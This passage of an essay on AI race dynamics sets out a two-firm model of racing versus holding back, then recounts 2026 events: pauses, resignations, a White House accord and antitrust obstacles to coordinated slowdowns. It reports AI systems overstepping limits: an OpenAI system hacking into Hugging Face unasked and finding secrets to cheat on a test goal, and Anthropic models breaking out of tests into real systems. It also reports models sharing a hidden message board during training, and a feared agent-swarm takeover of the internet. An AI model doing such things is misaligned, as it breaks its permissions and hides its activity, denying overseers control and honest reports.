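For example, if racing increases profits by 10% a year and safety advances at half of full speed, keeping to the threshold increases profits by 5% a year. Holding back is then more profitable if racing carries a risk of disaster above 5% a year. A 10% risk over a decade is only about 1% a year, so on these invented figures the firms would prefer to race. These firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to hold back.

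Even when both firms would be better off holding back, each may be tempted to race. The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to be above the threshold:

| Danger above the threshold | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Low | Both race |
| Intermediate | Both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other |
| High | Both can hold back, and racing whatever happens is no longer stable |

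The danger depends only on the more capable firm, so if two firms are level and one is sure to race, the other can't make anyone safer by slowing down, and it races too. Both can end up racing when neither wants to. But a firm that is ahead can reduce the danger by stopping. If the danger is high enough, it will stop to protect its own profits, even while its rival catches up.

This gives some support to the idea that a leading lab can usefully stop alone, but only if it stops early. Firms that are already past the threshold remain in danger while they wait for safety to catch up. If they are one year of racing past the threshold and safety advances at half of full speed, they must wait two years. If the danger is 10% a year, they would run an 18% risk of disaster during the pause. If they are far enough past the threshold, the firms in the model may keep racing instead.

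Labs find it harder to keep holding back when they can't see each other's progress. They use their newest models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm's progress becomes visible, profitable and dangerous only after a delay. A firm that secretly races can then build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see what labs have built. But the assumption that unreleased models are harmless looks doubtful. If they are dangerous from the start, a cheating firm risks disaster sooner, which gives it a reason not to cheat but makes cheating worse for everyone else.

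Faster safety research makes restraint easier in the model. But the firms might still race even if safety advanced almost as fast as they could, so a lab can't count on its alignment research alone to end the race. The model has only two firms, fewer than there are at the frontier.

### From Hugging Face to the White House

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. OpenAI said the system had gone to "extreme lengths" to reach a narrow testing goal and had found secret information it could use to cheat (ABC News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety*, 2026). Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* adds that OpenAI's models had shared what was in effect a message board for months during training, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack. At about the same time,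 Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems.

OpenAI responded with a partial pause, though reporters disagree about what it paused. Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that both companies suspended some evaluations while they improved their monitoring. Axios reported that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that both companies took steps to pause training. OpenAI didn't pause for long, and on 28 August it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

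More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they wrote that the world "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). They were asking for the means to slow down later, which is much easier to agree on than slowing down now.

In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Mowshowitz (2026), in a piece also titled *An Alien Mind*, summarised Pachocki as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own as needed, but also needed international coordination to enforce safety standards. According to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, OpenAI also reported on 6 September that its AI agents now did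 3.1 days of work for every day its people worked.

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had but were racing because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right that staff really believed AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

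Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen it compromise safety, but he feared that the pressure to race would force it to. His resignation is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. He left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which is good evidence that he was sincere. Hubinger's reply is more damaging because he was defending the company.

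Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the Trump administration's view on the day Coxon resigned. "We can't pause," he said, because China wouldn't, and if China pulled ahead on AI "nothing else matters". This is a better argument against stopping than against slowing down. A country with a nine-month lead could spend six of those months on safety and still be ahead, which is roughly how Aschenbrenner wanted to use a lead. Political views can also change quickly. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that governments have made efforts on this scale before when they had the will.

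On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Earlier that year he had dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI as untenable. In June he proposed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block releases, but he still thought it was too soon for anything more drastic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said he had changed his mind because AI was now speeding up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

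Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier lab, with access similar to an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and that their governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting the evaluators. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting" training. He also defended his opposition to a pause in 2023, when he thought researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. He compared studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

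Sam Altman said OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too, and Elon Musk said Amodei was right. On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by company boards, and reports that the White House was considering making them binding. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties yet. It also sets no limit on speed, so a lab could pass every audit while racing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

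On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) noted that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

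Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said the inadequacy of a 14-day wait nearly left him speechless. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach a critical level. Six waits of 14 days add up to at most 84 days, and less in practice, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, which at least reaches the low end of the year or two that Amodei wanted. The delay to training is a more impressive step than withholding Mythos Preview, which postponed sales, because Anthropic postponed building the model itself.

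### The obstacle of competition law

Amodei left the limits on speed to governments partly because the labs may not be free to agree on them. American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and courts treat some of these, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever the reason. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead warned that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic had suggested. He had argued in November 2025, in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of investigation could deter labs even from clearly beneficial cooperation.

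The law exists for a good reason. If the leading labs agreed not to train better models, they would save enormous sums on computing and keep charging for the models they had. The lab in front would also keep its lead. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei called for a slowdown when his own company was ahead, and asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Customers would be right to suspect such an agreement even if everyone who signed it was sincere.

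The government could remove some of the uncertainty without a new law. An article in Lawfare suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could announce that they will weigh the benefits and harms of good-faith safety research, rather than treat cooperation on it as automatically illegal. That would help labs share test results more than it would help them agree to slow down, because an agreement to slow down looks much more like an ordinary limit on output. Amodei has suggested that the government could issue waivers.

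Antitrust law is a weaker excuse than it may seem, however. It doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself, and companies can legally join in asking Congress for a law limiting how fast they develop AI. Such a law would also bind labs that would never have joined a voluntary agreement. But the labs' lobbying hasn't always matched their warnings. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

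### Whether the warnings count for the argument or against it

Defenders of mission-led labs can say that the autumn of 2026 went much as the founders hoped. People at the frontier saw the danger first, and the world listened when they described it. Anthropic let evaluators in, and OpenAI promised to do the same within a day. Amodei says such imitation is common. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies nearly always take more interest in it afterward. Amodei also changed his mind about slowing down when the evidence changed, as a careful lab's leader should.

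Critics can answer that the founders promised more than good warnings. They said that careful people at the frontier would make the technology safer. Eleven years later, OpenAI's chief scientist thinks no lab can responsibly continue at full speed for much longer, and Anthropic's head of alignment science says his company has no plan for superintelligence. Each lab cites the others as a reason to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence to set an example, which encourages its rivals to copy both the example and the race. Amodei partly agrees, accepting that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field.

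The warnings alone can't settle the dispute, because both sides would expect them. A lab that was reducing the danger would report what remained, and so would honest staff at a lab that was making it worse. The labs' later actions are better evidence. So far, they have influenced one another's safety practices a good deal but have had very little effect on the speed of the race. The measures that spread fastest, evaluators and audits, also let every lab continue development. Even the evaluators' position is less secure than it sounds, given that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October in a dispute that involved their contact with METR.

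Critics still have to explain what would have happened without these labs. Google or a Chinese company might have reached the same point later, with nobody inside the company calling for restraint. But if the danger is as serious as Hubinger says, the delay might have been very valuable, and outsiders could also have called for restraint.

Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend the delay to its next model if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January. Anthropic set that standard itself, but the evaluators now working inside the company may be able to tell whether it applies the standard.
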